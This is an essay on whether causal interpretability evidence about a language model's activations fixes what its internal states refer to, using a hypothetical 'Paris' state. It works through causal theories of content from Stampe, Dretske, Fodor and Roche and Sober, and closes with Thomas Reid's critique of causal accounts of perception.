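# Whether causal explanations of a neural network's activations settle what its internal states refer to

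## The question, and what is meant by an activation, a representation and a referent

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its developers choose the layout and the training procedure. Training then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody decides what any one of those numbers is for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research in which researchers try to work out what a trained network computes. They often describe their findings in terms of meaning, saying for example that one internal state represents the Golden Gate Bridge and another represents positive sentiment.

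Much of the evidence for such reports is causal. Researchers find out which inputs produce a state, change the state, and observe the output. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether causal facts of this kind can settle what a word or thought refers to. For neural networks, the question is whether a complete account of what causes an internal state, and what that state causes, would settle what the state is about.

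Suppose researchers examine a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of a text, and find an internal state that is active whenever the text concerns Paris. They label it "Paris". The state might refer to the city, to the word "Paris", to text about the city, or to a loose cluster of French associations, of which the city is the most common.

### Activations and features

A language model first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers). The transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention module adds in material from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of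 the field, describe the vector at a given position as a running sum. Leaving out some details of scaling, it is

h = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + …

where h₀ is the token's starting vector and each a and m is what the attention module and the MLP of one layer add to it. After the last layer the model converts h into a score for every possible next token.

The numbers in h are activations, which exist only while the network processes one input. Parameters are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same for every input. The Paris state is a pattern of activations, so whether it is present depends on the input text.

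Researchers once hoped to read such patterns off single units of the network, its "neurons". But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers turned to directions, which are combinations of units in fixed proportions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, h is roughly a weighted sum of such directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is a fixed direction and each α is its strength on the present input. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network uses far more directions than it has units by letting the directions overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues treat both hypotheses as working assumptions; some concepts, for instance, seem to lie along curved surfaces and have no single direction.

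A feature, in the neutral sense, is any direction or pattern that researchers treat as one unit of representation. The survey uses a stronger definition, in which a feature for a concept is a geometric structure whose activation predicts and causally influences the "presence or expression" of that concept. A state could meet this definition through either presence or expression, and a concept can be present without being expressed. For example, Paris can be the topic of a passage without the model ever going on to write "Paris".

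### Reading, copying, adding and decomposing

The simplest operation is reading a property from the activations with a probe. Researchers collect activations from, say, a thousand passages, half of them about Paris, and fit a small classifier, the probe, to predict from h whether a passage is about Paris. If the probe succeeds on new passages, the activations contain that information. A flexible enough probe can also score well by exploiting noise, so careful researchers fit the same probe to randomly assigned labels and report the gap between the two scores. Even a large gap doesn't show whether any later part of the network uses the information.

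Researchers can also copy activations from one run of the model into another, which is called activation patching. They run the model on a passage about Paris and store the activations at one location. They then run it on a passage about Rome, replace the activations at the same location with the stored ones, and let the computation continue. If the model now names France where it would have named Italy, that location carries something that affects the answer. Researchers use causal tracing, a form of patching, to find where a model retrieves a fact. Interchange interventions use the same swap to test whether a location plays the role of a variable in a simpler causal model of the task. The theory behind that test is called causal abstraction.

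Steering adds a vector instead of copying one. A common method takes the average activation over passages about Paris, subtracts the average over other passages, and adds a multiple of the difference, v, to the activation h during a new run, giving h + αv. If the output shifts towards Paris, the direction has causal influence. Barez and colleagues caution that the added vector may affect several features at once, or work through a pathway that does not correspond to any clean mechanism.

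The three operations so far start from a property that the researchers already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a second, smaller network that re-expresses h as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions and then rebuilds h from them. Its training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where z lists the strengths of the dictionary entries, D turns them back into an activation vector, and λ sets the price of using many entries. Nothing in this formula mentions Paris. The label arrives afterwards, when a person or another model looks at the passages on which an entry is most active and writes a description of what they have in common. The choice of dictionary matters too: with different settings researchers get coarser or finer entries, and they have no agreed ground for preferring one set. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability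 Needs Philosophy*, doubt that there is a single correct decomposition to find.

Researchers call nearly all of this work "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguished four uses of the word, two of which concern which community a researcher belongs to. Only the narrowest technical use requires a claim about causes, and probes and sparse autoencoders meet that requirement only when combined with an intervention. A causal-mechanistic explanation in this narrow sense identifies internal parts, what causes them and what they do. The survey's example is "This MLP retrieves factual knowledge about Paris", the kind of finding that causal tracing yields. The survey warns that this finding may be incomplete, since other parts of the network may contribute to the same answer. A full list of the parts would solve that problem, but it would not explain what makes the knowledge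 about Paris.

### Vehicle, content and reference

Part of the trouble is that "feature" is used both for something inside a network and for something in the world that the network detects. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's post addressed to interpretability researchers, collects examples of both uses. In their 2020 paper on circuits, Olah and colleagues wrote that "Features are connected by weights", which means that features are inside the network, but they also described neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of the dog.

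Philosophers distinguish these as vehicle and content. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that does the representing, such as a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents the world as containing or being like. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the layout of the territory is the content. The four operations work well for questions about the vehicle, such as which layer holds the Paris direction. Whether that direction is about the city or the word is a question about content. Some experimental work also uses the distinction. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), a study of moving states from one language model to another, uses it to set the scope of its causal claim.

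Reference is the part of content that picks out a particular thing, kind or property. "The capital of France" and "the city where the Eiffel Tower stands" have the same referent but different content, because they describe the same city in different ways. Williams and colleagues point out that a network might also represent a whole fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France. Reference to Paris would be one part of that representation. A false representation can still refer, as when someone who thinks that Paris is in Belgium has a false belief about Paris.

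A representation can be false, whereas information, in the sense used here, is always true. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) defines information as whatever one can learn from a thing's causal history, and representation as what the thing is meant to represent. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) draws the same distinction with tree rings, which carry information about a tree's age even if no system uses them to stand for it. On this view, even a strong statistical dependence between a state and a condition in the world does not make the state a representation of that condition.

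Researchers disagree about how much more a state needs to count as a representation. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) sort the answers of several disciplines by whether a representation must carry information, carry it in a usable form, or play a part in what the system does. The first standard is the loosest. It suits much of machine learning, but it gives no way to choose among the things a state carries information about. Their example is a cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one. Its response correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and an element of texture, so by the loosest standard it represents all three.

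In a 2023 paper on representation in language processing, Harding required that a representation carry information, that the system use that information, and that misrepresentation be possible. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps conditions similar to the first two but drops the third, arguing that it does not independently help explain what makes a state a representation. That may be right, but error still matters to the question of reference, because nobody can say that the Paris state was wrongly active on a given passage without first saying what it refers to.

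### What the Paris state might refer to

The candidates occur together in ordinary passages, since text about Paris usually contains the word "Paris" and something French. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) separates them with a less ordinary case, the contrast between Paris, France and Paris, Texas. For each candidate, the table shows whether the state should be active in each of three test passages if it refers to that candidate and makes no mistakes.

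| Candidate referent | Passage about Paris, Texas | Passage about the French capital that never names it | Passage about Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city in France | No | Yes | No |
| The word "Paris" | Yes | No | No |
| Text about the city | No | Yes | No |
| French associations | No | Yes | Yes |

The city and text about the city have identical rows, and more passages of this kind would not distinguish them. The city affects a text-only model only through text, so the city indirectly causes whatever text about Paris causes. Philosophers call this the distality problem. The proviso about mistakes also matters, because if the state is active for Paris, Texas, it may refer to the word "Paris", or it may refer to the French city and have misfired. Deciding between these is an instance of the disjunction problem.

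Choosing the wrong referent would cause problems for anyone who relied on the label. Suppose a security team uses the state as an alarm for conversations about attacking Paris. If the state tracks the word "Paris", the alarm will miss a user who writes "the French capital". If it tracks French associations, the team will have to read many conversations about Lyon. The team would get no warning of either error. Barez and colleagues note that monitors of this type can fail silently when a feature stops tracking the concept in its label.

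Confusing the city with text about the city would matter less for the alarm, which only has to pick out conversations, than for an auditor who wanted to know whether the model holds false information about Paris. A state that merely marks the topic of a passage can't be true or false about the city, so the auditor would have to look elsewhere.

### Two senses of "fix"

To say that causal facts fix what a state refers to can mean that they are evidence of what it refers to, or that they make it refer to that thing. A bank clerk checks a banknote's security thread for evidence that the note is genuine, but the note is genuine because the central bank issued it, and a note with a flawless thread can still be a forgery.

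Causal facts could help researchers find out what the Paris state refers to (the evidential reading), or they could be what makes the state refer to that thing (the constitutive reading). Williams and colleagues draw the same distinction between theories of content, which explain why a state represents cats rather than dogs or "cat-shaped things", and methods for discovering what a state represents.

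Someone can accept the evidential claim and deny the constitutive one. Some philosophers hold that a state gets its content from a structural match between the system's internal activity and some domain outside it, much as a map does. They can treat a patching experiment as evidence of that structure without accepting that reference consists in the causal effects. The reverse is also possible, because reference might consist in causal history and present-day experiments might be a poor guide to that history.

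The constitutive claim implies that two states that agree in all the relevant causal facts must refer to the same thing, so a single clear counterexample would refute it. The evidential claim can be true despite occasional exceptions, but it requires the causal facts to make one candidate referent much more likely than its plausible rivals. How hard that is depends on which rivals one considers plausible. A few well-chosen passages are enough to rule out the word "Paris", but ruling out text about the city takes a different kind of evidence.

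### Three bodies of causal fact

So far "the relevant causal facts" has been left vague, and there are three quite different bodies of them.

Run-time facts concern what happens inside the trained model while it processes one input, such as which tokens activated the Paris state and which later activations and outputs that state changed. Training facts concern how the model got its parameters, including which texts it was trained on and how the training procedure changed the parameters in response. World-to-text facts concern how those texts came to exist. People lived in Paris, visited it, governed it and wrote about it, and others copied what they wrote.

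Rhee describes a chain in which things in the world shape human practice, practice shapes language, language shapes training data, training shapes parameters, and parameters shape activations and outputs. Interpretability experiments mostly work on the last link. Barez and colleagues likewise say that most research in their own field treats a trained model as static.

Some researchers study earlier causes by comparing saved copies of a model from different stages of training. Others use training-data attribution, which estimates how much particular documents contributed to a given output and can identify influential documents even where no wording matches. Attribution does not trace where a document's content came from. It may show that a travel article helped to produce an answer about Paris, but not whether its writer had been there, had paraphrased a guidebook or had made the whole thing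 up.

A hypothetical pair of networks shows why the division matters. Developers train one on ordinary text, including a great deal about Paris. They train the other by the same procedure on a corpus that is identical word for word, but written entirely by novelists about an imaginary city they happened to call "Paris". The two networks end up with the same parameters. Every probe, patch, steering vector and sparse autoencoder gives the same result on both, and comparing their training runs reveals no difference. If only one network has a state that refers to the French capital, then run-time facts do not constitute reference, even when combined with training facts. If the two states refer to the same thing, the referent must be something that both networks share, and the city is not an obvious candidate.

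## Causal theories of representation and the problem of choosing among causes

Philosophers ran into this difficulty well before language models. From the late 1970s, a group of them, several at the University of Wisconsin, tried to explain in terms of causes how a pattern of firing neurons could be about a dog. Their theories are the most direct attempts to defend the constitutive claim.

### The simple causal theory

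According to the simplest causal theory of representation, a state is about whatever causes it. If dogs cause a certain pattern of activity in someone's brain, the pattern means "dog".

The main alternative to causal theories was that a state represents whatever it resembles, as a picture seems to. Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, gave two reasons for preferring causes. Resemblance is symmetric, but a portrait represents its sitter without the sitter representing the portrait. Resemblance also fails to single out individuals, since two tigers can look exactly alike even though only one of them left a particular set of prints. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* has a similar case, in which a photograph of one of two identical twins is of Judy and not Trudy because Judy stood in front of the camera.

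Fodor also wanted an explanation of the form "R represents S if and only if C", where the condition C contains no words such as "means", "refers" or "intends", because using them would make the explanation circular. A condition stated in terms of causation avoids these words, and much of the later argument is about whether refinements of the theory avoid them too.

The simple causal theory fails because states have too many causes. In the encyclopedia entry, Adams and Aizawa group the unwanted causes of a "dog" state into four kinds. A fox can cause the state in poor light. A dose of LSD or an electrode in the brain can also cause it, as can the question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" Finally, when the sight of a dog causes the state, the dog acts through its image on the retina, so that image is also a cause.

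### Two separate demands

Theories that determine meaning by correlation face the disjunction problem. Suppose dogs usually cause an internal state, but a fox at dusk occasionally causes it too. If correlation determines meaning, the state means "dog or fox at dusk", because it correlates better with that than with "dog". The state is then correct when a fox causes it, although we would naturally call that a mistake. The same reasoning applies to every other apparent mistake, so no state could ever misrepresent anything.

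People often describe the problem of choosing among causes as the problem of explaining false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives a counterexample in which a question about Fido makes someone think of dogs without making them believe anything false. A causal theory still has to explain why the thought is about dogs and not the question.

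When someone sees a dog, light reflected from the dog forms an image on the retina, the image triggers activity in the early visual system, and that activity causes an internal state. A causal theory has to explain why the state is about the dog and not about a later link in the chain, such as the retinal image. This is the distality problem, and it would remain even if nobody ever made a mistake.

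Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, treat the disjunction problem and the distality problem as separate tests. Solving the first requires choosing between a candidate and a logically wider one that holds at the same moment, while solving the second requires choosing between earlier and later events.

### Stampe and normal conditions

Dennis Stampe, in a 1977 paper that started much of this literature, counted only the causes that operate when conditions are normal, which excludes LSD, electrodes and bad light. His example was a tree stump. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so twelve rings represent an age of twelve years. A drought or wood-boring insects can change the number of rings, and then the rings misrepresent the tree's age.

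This does not solve the distality problem, because a dog seen in perfect light still acts through an image on the retina. It also does not determine whether the content is "dog" or "dog in good light". Fodor's main objection is that Stampe's clause settles, at best, what the rings represent when conditions are normal, while a theory of error has to explain what they represent when conditions are abnormal. Rings made by insects might represent the damage done by insects, rather than misrepresent the tree's age. Assuming that abnormal rings have the same content as normal ones presupposes a solution to the disjunction problem.

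A defender can reply that instruments seem to work as Stampe described. When a voltmeter with corroded terminals reads zero, nobody concludes that it represents "no voltage or corroded terminals". Fodor agreed, but he thought this was because a voltmeter is for measuring voltage. He contrasted it with a coin in his pocket, whose diameter varies with both the air temperature and his body temperature. The coin isn't for measuring anything, so there is no reason to call one temperature what it represents and the other a background condition.

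So "normal" seems to depend on purpose, and an instrument's purpose comes from its maker's intentions, which the theory is not allowed to invoke. In 1984 Fodor thought natural purposes might replace those intentions. Teleosemantics develops that idea by tying content to what a state was selected or trained to do. But Fodor also saw that if a state is always correct when its mechanism is working normally, then every error requires a malfunction. Someone with healthy eyes can still misidentify a fox at dusk.

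### Dretske, information and the learning period

Fred Dretske began from Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Adams, in *Informational turn in philosophy*, explains the attraction: the world could take the place of Shannon's source and the mind the place of his receiver. Dretske's definition, which The Informational Turn quotes, is that a signal r carries the information that s is F when

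P(s is F given r and k) = 1, and P(s is F given k alone) < 1

where k stands for background knowledge. A correlation that happens to hold is not enough. In his own summary, Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, described the content of a signal as the condition at the source on which the signal lawfully depends. Roughly, a state then means the most specific information that it carries about its object.

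Requiring a probability of exactly 1 is severe, because if a fox ever triggers the state, then the state does not carry the information that a dog is present. Suppes objected in *Probability and information* (1983), a commentary on Dretske's book, that some errors cannot be eliminated and that scientists have had a probabilistic theory of such errors since the eighteenth century. Relaxing the requirement to, say, 0.95 raises the question of why it shouldn't be 0.949.

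Information in Dretske's sense is never false, so he used learning to explain how error is possible. While someone is learning about dogs, a teacher makes sure that only clear views of real dogs trigger a particular internal state. The state acquires its content during that period. Afterwards a fox at dusk may trigger it, but by then the state means "dog", so the learner has made a mistake.

Fodor thought this appeal to a learning period "ingenious but hopeless". He objected that there is no moment when a person stops learning a word and starts using it in earnest, and that the account applies only to learned states, so that no innate state could ever be false. His decisive argument concerns a learner who finishes training on Friday and mistakes a fox for a dog on Saturday. If the same fox had appeared in the same light on Thursday, it would have triggered the same state. The training therefore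 produced a lawful connection with "dog or fox at dusk", even if no fox happened to appear during training.

Dretske could hardly dismiss causes that never operated, because his own view treated them as relevant to meaning. Fodor mentions Dretske's treatment of a case in which a planet has both water and a different liquid, XYZ, and someone there learns the word "water" only from samples of XYZ. According to Dretske, that person's word means "H₂O or XYZ", since H₂O would have produced the same response.

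The remaining reply is that the teacher would have corrected the learner on Thursday. A fox in the learning period would have led to a correction, and a dog would not. This separates dogs from foxes, but it relies on what the teacher intends the learner to learn. Intentions are themselves about things, so the theory would be explaining the learner's reference by means of the teacher's.

The complaint about the end of learning is much weaker for a neural network, because developers stop training at a definite step, but the argument about the fox is just as strong. If a passage about Paris, Texas activates the Paris state now, the same passage would have activated it at the last step of training. The network also does not quite have a teacher, because the usual training procedure for a language model penalises bad predictions of the next token but has no separate penalty for an internal state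 that is active on the wrong passage.

### Fodor and asymmetric dependence

Fodor published his own solution in 1987 and revised it in 1990. He wanted to explain how a mental symbol keeps its meaning whatever sets it off on a given occasion, a feature that *Asymmetrical dependence between causal laws does not account for meaning* (1998) calls robustness. He proposed that mistakes depend on correct uses, but not the other way round. Foxes set off the dog state only because people take them for dogs, and that could not happen if dogs did not set it off. But dogs would still set it off if everyone learned to recognise foxes.

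As Adams and Aizawa state the theory in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a symbol means X if three conditions hold.

1. It is a law that Xs cause the symbol.
2. If anything else, Y, actually causes the symbol, then Y's power to cause it depends on X's power to cause it, and X's power does not depend on Y's in the same way.
3. The dependence holds at a single time. Breaking the link from X would at once break the link from Y.

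Pavlov's dogs show why the third condition is there. A bell makes the dog salivate only because food did so earlier, but salivation doesn't mean "food". The bell's effect depends on what the dog learned in the past, so someone could now break the link from food to salivation and leave the link from the bell intact.

The theory handles the fox case well. If dogs could no longer cause the state, foxes couldn't either, but foxes could lose that power without dogs losing it, so the state means "dog". The theory answers the question about Fido in the same way. Its conditions are meant to be sufficient for meaning but not necessary, so symbols such as "plus" and "unicorn" could get their meaning in some other way.

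Electrodes are a harder case, because they can set off almost any pattern of neural activity. Their power to do so doesn't depend on dogs, which breaks the second condition. A defender can point to the word "actually", since very few people have electrodes in their heads. That defence would be much weaker for a neural network, because researchers who steer a model routinely set off states with no relevant text in the input.

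It is also unclear why the dependence should hold. The state is a set of neurochemical events, and one would expect many things to be able to cause those events independently. The obvious explanation, that the state means "dog" and people associate foxes with dogs, assumes the meaning that the dependence was supposed to explain.

Fodor's theory has the most trouble with distality, that is, with explaining why a state means a distant cause, such as dogs, rather than a nearer one, such as a retinal image. Suppose first, unrealistically, that dogs cause the state through only one type of retinal image. Changing how dogs look would break the link from dogs to the state but leave the link from the image intact. Breaking the link from the image would also break the link from dogs. The link from dogs therefore depends on the link from the image and not the reverse, so by Fodor's conditions the state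 means the image.

Fodor gave two reasons for thinking that his theory does not make states refer to sensory stimulation, and Adams and Aizawa (1997) disputed them in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections*. One reason is that dogs cause the state in many ways, through thousands of different images and through barking. Dogs could still cause the state if any one of these were lost, so the link from dogs does not depend on any single image. Adams and Aizawa answer that the link from a given image does not depend on the link from dogs either. The theory's second condition therefore fails, and the state has no meaning under the theory.

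The Paris state in a text-only model is close to the unrealistic case. If every writer stopped mentioning the city, the city would no longer influence the state, but old passages about Paris would still activate it. If passages about Paris could no longer activate the state, the city would lose its influence too. By Fodor's test, this kind of text is a better candidate for the referent than the city is.

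### A worked example

The theories discussed so far use laws, norms and dependences. A simpler approach uses only frequencies. It is appealing for neural networks because researchers can count how often a state is active on millions of inputs.

In an invented case, someone looks at a field on 1,000 occasions. A dog is there on 100 occasions, and 90 of these dogs trigger state S. A fox is there at dusk on another 20, and 12 of these foxes trigger S. On the other 880, neither is there and S stays inactive. A dog-like image forms on the retina in exactly the 102 cases in which S is active. The table gives each candidate's score under three rules. Under each rule, S refers to the candidate C with the highest score.

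| Rule | Dog | Dog or fox at dusk | Dog-like image |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(C given S) | 90/102 = 0.88 | 102/102 = 1.00 | 102/102 = 1.00 |
| P(S given C) | 90/100 = 0.90 | 102/120 = 0.85 | 102/102 = 1.00 |
| P(C given S) − P(C) | 0.88 − 0.10 = 0.78 | 1.00 − 0.12 = 0.88 | 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90 |

The first rule ranks candidates by how likely each one is when the state is active. It ranks "dog or fox at dusk" above "dog", and it would rank the wider candidate higher in any such case, because the wider candidate includes everything the narrower one does.

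The second rule scores each candidate by how reliably it triggers the state. "Dog" scores higher than the disjunction, because only 60 per cent of the foxes trigger S and including them lowers the score. Robert Rupert's "best test" theory of 1999 rests on the same idea. In the encyclopedia's illustration, one kind of thing triggers a mental term in four of six encounters and another triggers it in three of three. The term refers to the second kind, although the first has triggered it more often. The second rule solves the disjunction problem but not the distality problem, because it also gives the image a perfect score.

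The third rule measures how much the state raises the candidate's probability. It gives the wrong answer for both the fox and the image.

### Roche and Sober's result

Roche and Sober examined a whole family of rules, which they call purely probabilistic causal theories. The only inputs to such a theory are a list of candidates, all of them possible causes of the state, and a probability distribution over the candidates and the state. They listed eight theories, T1 to T8, and asked which could handle each problem.

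Roche and Sober made the tests very easy to pass. A theory passes a test if it selects X and nothing else under at least one probability distribution that meets the test's conditions, however unrealistic that distribution is. For the disjunction problem, the conditions are that X and Y exclude each other, each sometimes occurs together with the state, and "X or Y" is not certain. For the distality problem, each event in the chain must make the later events more likely, and each link must screen off what came before it. Screening off means, for example, that once one knows whether the image occurred, learning whether a dog was there makes no difference to the probability of the state. A theory that passes both tests, even with a different distribution for each, solves what Roche and Sober call the hard problem.

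| Theory | S has content X if and only if | Disjunction | Distality |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | P(X given S) = 1 | Fails | Fails |
| T2 | P(S given X) = 1 | Passes | Fails |
| T3, T4 | S and X raise each other's probability | Passes | Fails |
| T5 | P(X given S) is higher than for any rival | Fails | Passes |
| T6 | P(S given X) is higher than for any rival | Passes | Fails |
| T7 | P(X given S) − P(X) is higher than for any rival | Passes | Fails |
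| T8 | P(S given X) − P(S) is higher than for any rival | Passes | Fails |

T3 and T4 are equivalent, so Roche and Sober count seven basic theories. Strictly there are six, because T8 subtracts the same number, P(S), from every candidate's T6 score, so the two theories always give the same answer. This doesn't affect the result.

T5 fails the disjunction test for the reason given in the worked example. T1 fails because P(X given S) cannot equal 1 if S sometimes occurs with Y, which excludes X.

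The failures on distality come from a fact about causal chains. Write X for the dog and I for the image. When the image screens off the dog from the state,

P(S given X) − P(S) = [P(I given X) − P(I)] / [1 − P(I)] × [P(S given I) − P(S)]

The fraction is smaller than 1 unless dogs always produce the image. In the worked example it is 0.798/0.898, or about 0.89. The dog therefore raises the probability of the state by less than the image does, which rules out T2, T6 and T8 in every case that meets the conditions. A similar argument rules out T7. T3 and T4 fail for a different reason. Both the dog and the image raise the probability of the state, so these theories count both as its content.

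Roche and Sober credit Marc Artiga and Miguel Ángel Sebastián with an earlier version of the worry, about a brain region that responds to faces. If activity there depends statistically on faces, it will normally depend at least as much on neurons in early vision that respond to the same faces, and a statistical theory would then imply that the region represents those neurons. Roche and Sober proved for T6 what the earlier paper had only asserted.

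T5 does pass the distality test. Suppose that on 1,000 occasions a dog is present 300 times, and that a clear image forms on 100 of those 300. The state is active whenever the image forms, and also at random on a tenth of the other 900 occasions, 20 with a dog and 70 without. A dog is present in 120 of the 190 activations (0.63) and the image in only 100 (0.53), so T5 selects the dog. But it does so only because of the 20 occasions when a dog was present and the state was active at random. Roche and Sober's own distribution works in the same way, with scores of 0.676 for the right candidate and 0.632 for the nearer cause. They describe passing such weak tests as a "minor victory" and failing them as fatal.

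Combining the seven theories does not help, whether in the 120 hybrids joined by "and" or the 120 joined by "or". An "and" hybrid that includes T5 can never select "dog" over "dog or fox", and one that includes T2, T6, T7 or T8 can never select the dog over the image. The only other "and" hybrid, T1 with T3/T4, fails because T1 rules out "dog" whenever a fox can trigger the state. The "or" hybrids admit too much. Any that includes T5 admits "dog or fox", and any that includes T3/T4, T6, T7 or T8 admits the image. The only one left, "T1 or T2", also fails to select the dog over the image.

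### Attempts to escape the result

Roche and Sober consider three responses. One is to weaken each condition so that it is only sufficient for content or only necessary. A merely sufficient condition never rules anything out, so it cannot exclude the disjunction or the image. The merely necessary versions pass and fail the same tests as the originals.

Another response is to change the statistic. Roche and Sober tried Pearson's correlation coefficient and found that the nearer cause always correlates better with the state. They also tried mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. But the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that the state cannot carry more information about the dog than about the image if the dog affects the state only through the image.

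They thought it more promising to look for an unusual measure of support. Their example, T11, scores each candidate by P(X given S)² − P(X)². It passes both tests, so no general impossibility proof can cover every purely probabilistic theory. But they can give no reason for squaring the probabilities rather than cubing them, and T11 fails if the disjunction test is made slightly more realistic. Suppose that foxes, like dogs, make the state more likely. The score of "dog or fox" is then the dog's score plus the fox's score plus a further positive amount, so the disjunction scores higher than "dog".

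T7 also fails the harder test. Nothing is both a dog and a fox, so the probability of "dog or fox" is the sum of the two probabilities. T7 therefore yields "dog" rather than "dog or fox" only if an active state makes a fox less likely than before. But when people mistake foxes for dogs, an active state makes a fox more likely.

A referee suggested to Roche and Sober that dogs produce a different retinal image each time, so "dog" would be more probable, given the state, than any one image. This resembles the defence of Fodor's theory that appeals to many routes, and it has a similar weakness, because the collection of all those images, taken as a single candidate, may be at least as probable as "dog". The suggestion also relies on T5, which fails the disjunction test.

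### Theories that the result does not touch

The result does not cover theories that require a further input. Fodor's is one, because it depends on which causal links would survive the loss of others, and two systems with the same frequencies could differ in this. Stampe's is another, because it needs a standard of normality. T1 resembles Dretske's theory, but Dretske used only probabilities from the learning period and required the most specific information, so refuting T1 does not by itself refute his theory.

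Artiga (2012) reports that, in Jesse Prinz's account, a concept refers to X only if it covaries lawfully with X and X is its "incipient cause", roughly the thing that gave rise to the concept. Rupert's theory avoids the problem differently, because he applied it only to natural kinds such as species and chemical substances. That restriction excludes "dog or fox at dusk" and probably retinal images. It also excludes the Paris state, because a city is not a natural kind. Teleosemantics and causal-historical theories of names, which trace a name back to the origin of its use, both rely on history, and the problem doesn't affect them either.

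A theory can escape the result without solving the two problems, and Stampe, Dretske and Fodor all had trouble with at least one of them before Roche and Sober wrote. Roche and Sober do not think they have refuted the probabilistic approach, which they regard as a research programme with most of its possible theories still unexamined.

Even so, their proof has a clear consequence for text-only language models. Once training is over, the city can affect the Paris state only through the input text, so the tokens screen off the city. If the state referred to whatever triggers it most reliably, text fitting some description would always be a better candidate than the city. If it referred to whatever is most probable when it is active, a wide enough disjunction would always do at least as well. Counting activations on more passages would make the estimates of reliability and probability more precise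 without changing which candidate scores highest.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, reach a similar conclusion about machine learning in general. They argue that methods which measure only how activations vary with inputs cannot solve the disjunction problem, however closely the states of different models agree. They find it more promising to study what the rest of the network does with a state, and think mechanistic analysis could in principle help clarify the state's content.

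## Thomas Reid and other critics of causal accounts of perception

Stampe, Dretske and Fodor assumed that causes determine what a state is about, and disagreed only over which causes count. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid (1710–1796) had rejected that assumption two centuries earlier. He accepted that objects affect the brain through the sense organs and nerves, but denied that this explained how people perceive those objects.

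Reid argued against what he called the theory of ideas, which he summarized as "nothing is perceived but what is in the mind which perceives it" (quoted in Sneath, *The Philosophy of Reid*, an 1892 edition of Reid's first book). On this theory, someone who looks at the sun perceives an idea of the sun, and perceives the sun itself only by means of that idea. Reid found the theory in Descartes, Locke and Berkeley, and had believed it as a young man. He began to doubt it after reading David Hume, who used it to argue that our sensations give us no good reason to believe in external objects. Reid replied in 1764 with *An Inquiry into the Human Mind on the Principles of Common Sense* (Reid, 1997), and at greater length in 1785 with *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*.

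### What Reid accepted

Reid describes the physical process of perception in the second of the *Essays*, titled *The Powers we have by means of our External senses* in Jonathan Bennett's modern English version (Reid, 2006). An object acts on a sense organ, either by touching it or through a medium such as light or air, then the organ acts on a nerve, and the nerve acts on the brain. After the brain, he wrote, "the rest is all intellectual". Part of his evidence for this physical sequence was that perception stops when someone cuts the nerve or ties it tightly, even if the organ is healthy and the object is still acting on it.

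Reid used the word "impression" for whatever change occurs in the sense organ, nerves or brain. He thought impressions vary with the objects that make them, and sensations and perceptions vary with the impressions, because otherwise our senses would deceive us. So he would not have been surprised if a physiologist could work out from someone's brain which object was in front of them.

Reid doubted that discovering how the brain responds to objects would explain perception. He took from Newton the rule that a proposed cause must really exist and must be sufficient to produce its effect. David Hartley, a physician, had proposed that objects set tiny particles of the nerves and brain vibrating, and that these vibrations cause all our sensations and ideas. Reid replied that nobody had shown that the vibrations existed. He contrasted them with the vibrations of air in sound, which do exist and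 match what we hear, since stronger vibrations sound louder and faster ones sound higher. If Hartley had found an equally close match in the brain, Reid would have accepted it as good science. But he thought that even for sound, nobody could explain why a vibration should produce a sensation.

### Three inferences that Reid rejected

Philosophers had noticed that an impression always comes before a perception, and some concluded that the impression produces the perception. Reid objected that day and night always follow each other, yet neither causes the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Reid*, he also held the more radical view that only agents are causes in the strict sense, or "efficient causes", and that science discovers laws, which are general truths about what happens. On this view, a change in the brain could not be the efficient cause of anything,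 because it is not an agent.

Few people now use "cause" so strictly, and in the ordinary sense Reid's own evidence counts against him. Day and night follow each other because the earth turns, and neither causes the other. But cutting a nerve stops perception, which is good evidence that activity in the nerve helps to cause it. A weaker form of his objection survives, because someone could know that a brain state causes a perception and still not know why the perception is of a pin.

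Reid also thought it was a mistake to infer from objects making impressions on the body that they make impressions on the mind. He thought people were picturing the mind as a body that must be pushed before it can do anything. He argued that when someone perceives a wall, the perceiver does something and the wall does nothing. He added that it is hard to say what an impression on an immaterial mind could be. That last argument fails if the mind is the brain, or something the brain does, because objects do change the brain. Still, an object can change something that doesn't perceive it, as a pin does when it marks wax.

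Reid also rejected the step from impressions in the brain to images in the brain, which the mind supposedly perceives in place of external objects. An image does form on the retina, but the optic nerve is opaque, so light cannot carry the image further. He said nobody could explain what an image of a smell, or of hardness, would be. He added that people do not perceive their own brains, and learned only from dissection that they had them. Neuroscientists have since found that parts of the visual cortex preserve the layout of the retina, so Reid was too confident that the brain contains nothing like an image. But the theory of ideas also requires the mind to perceive the image, and nobody perceives the layout of their own visual cortex.

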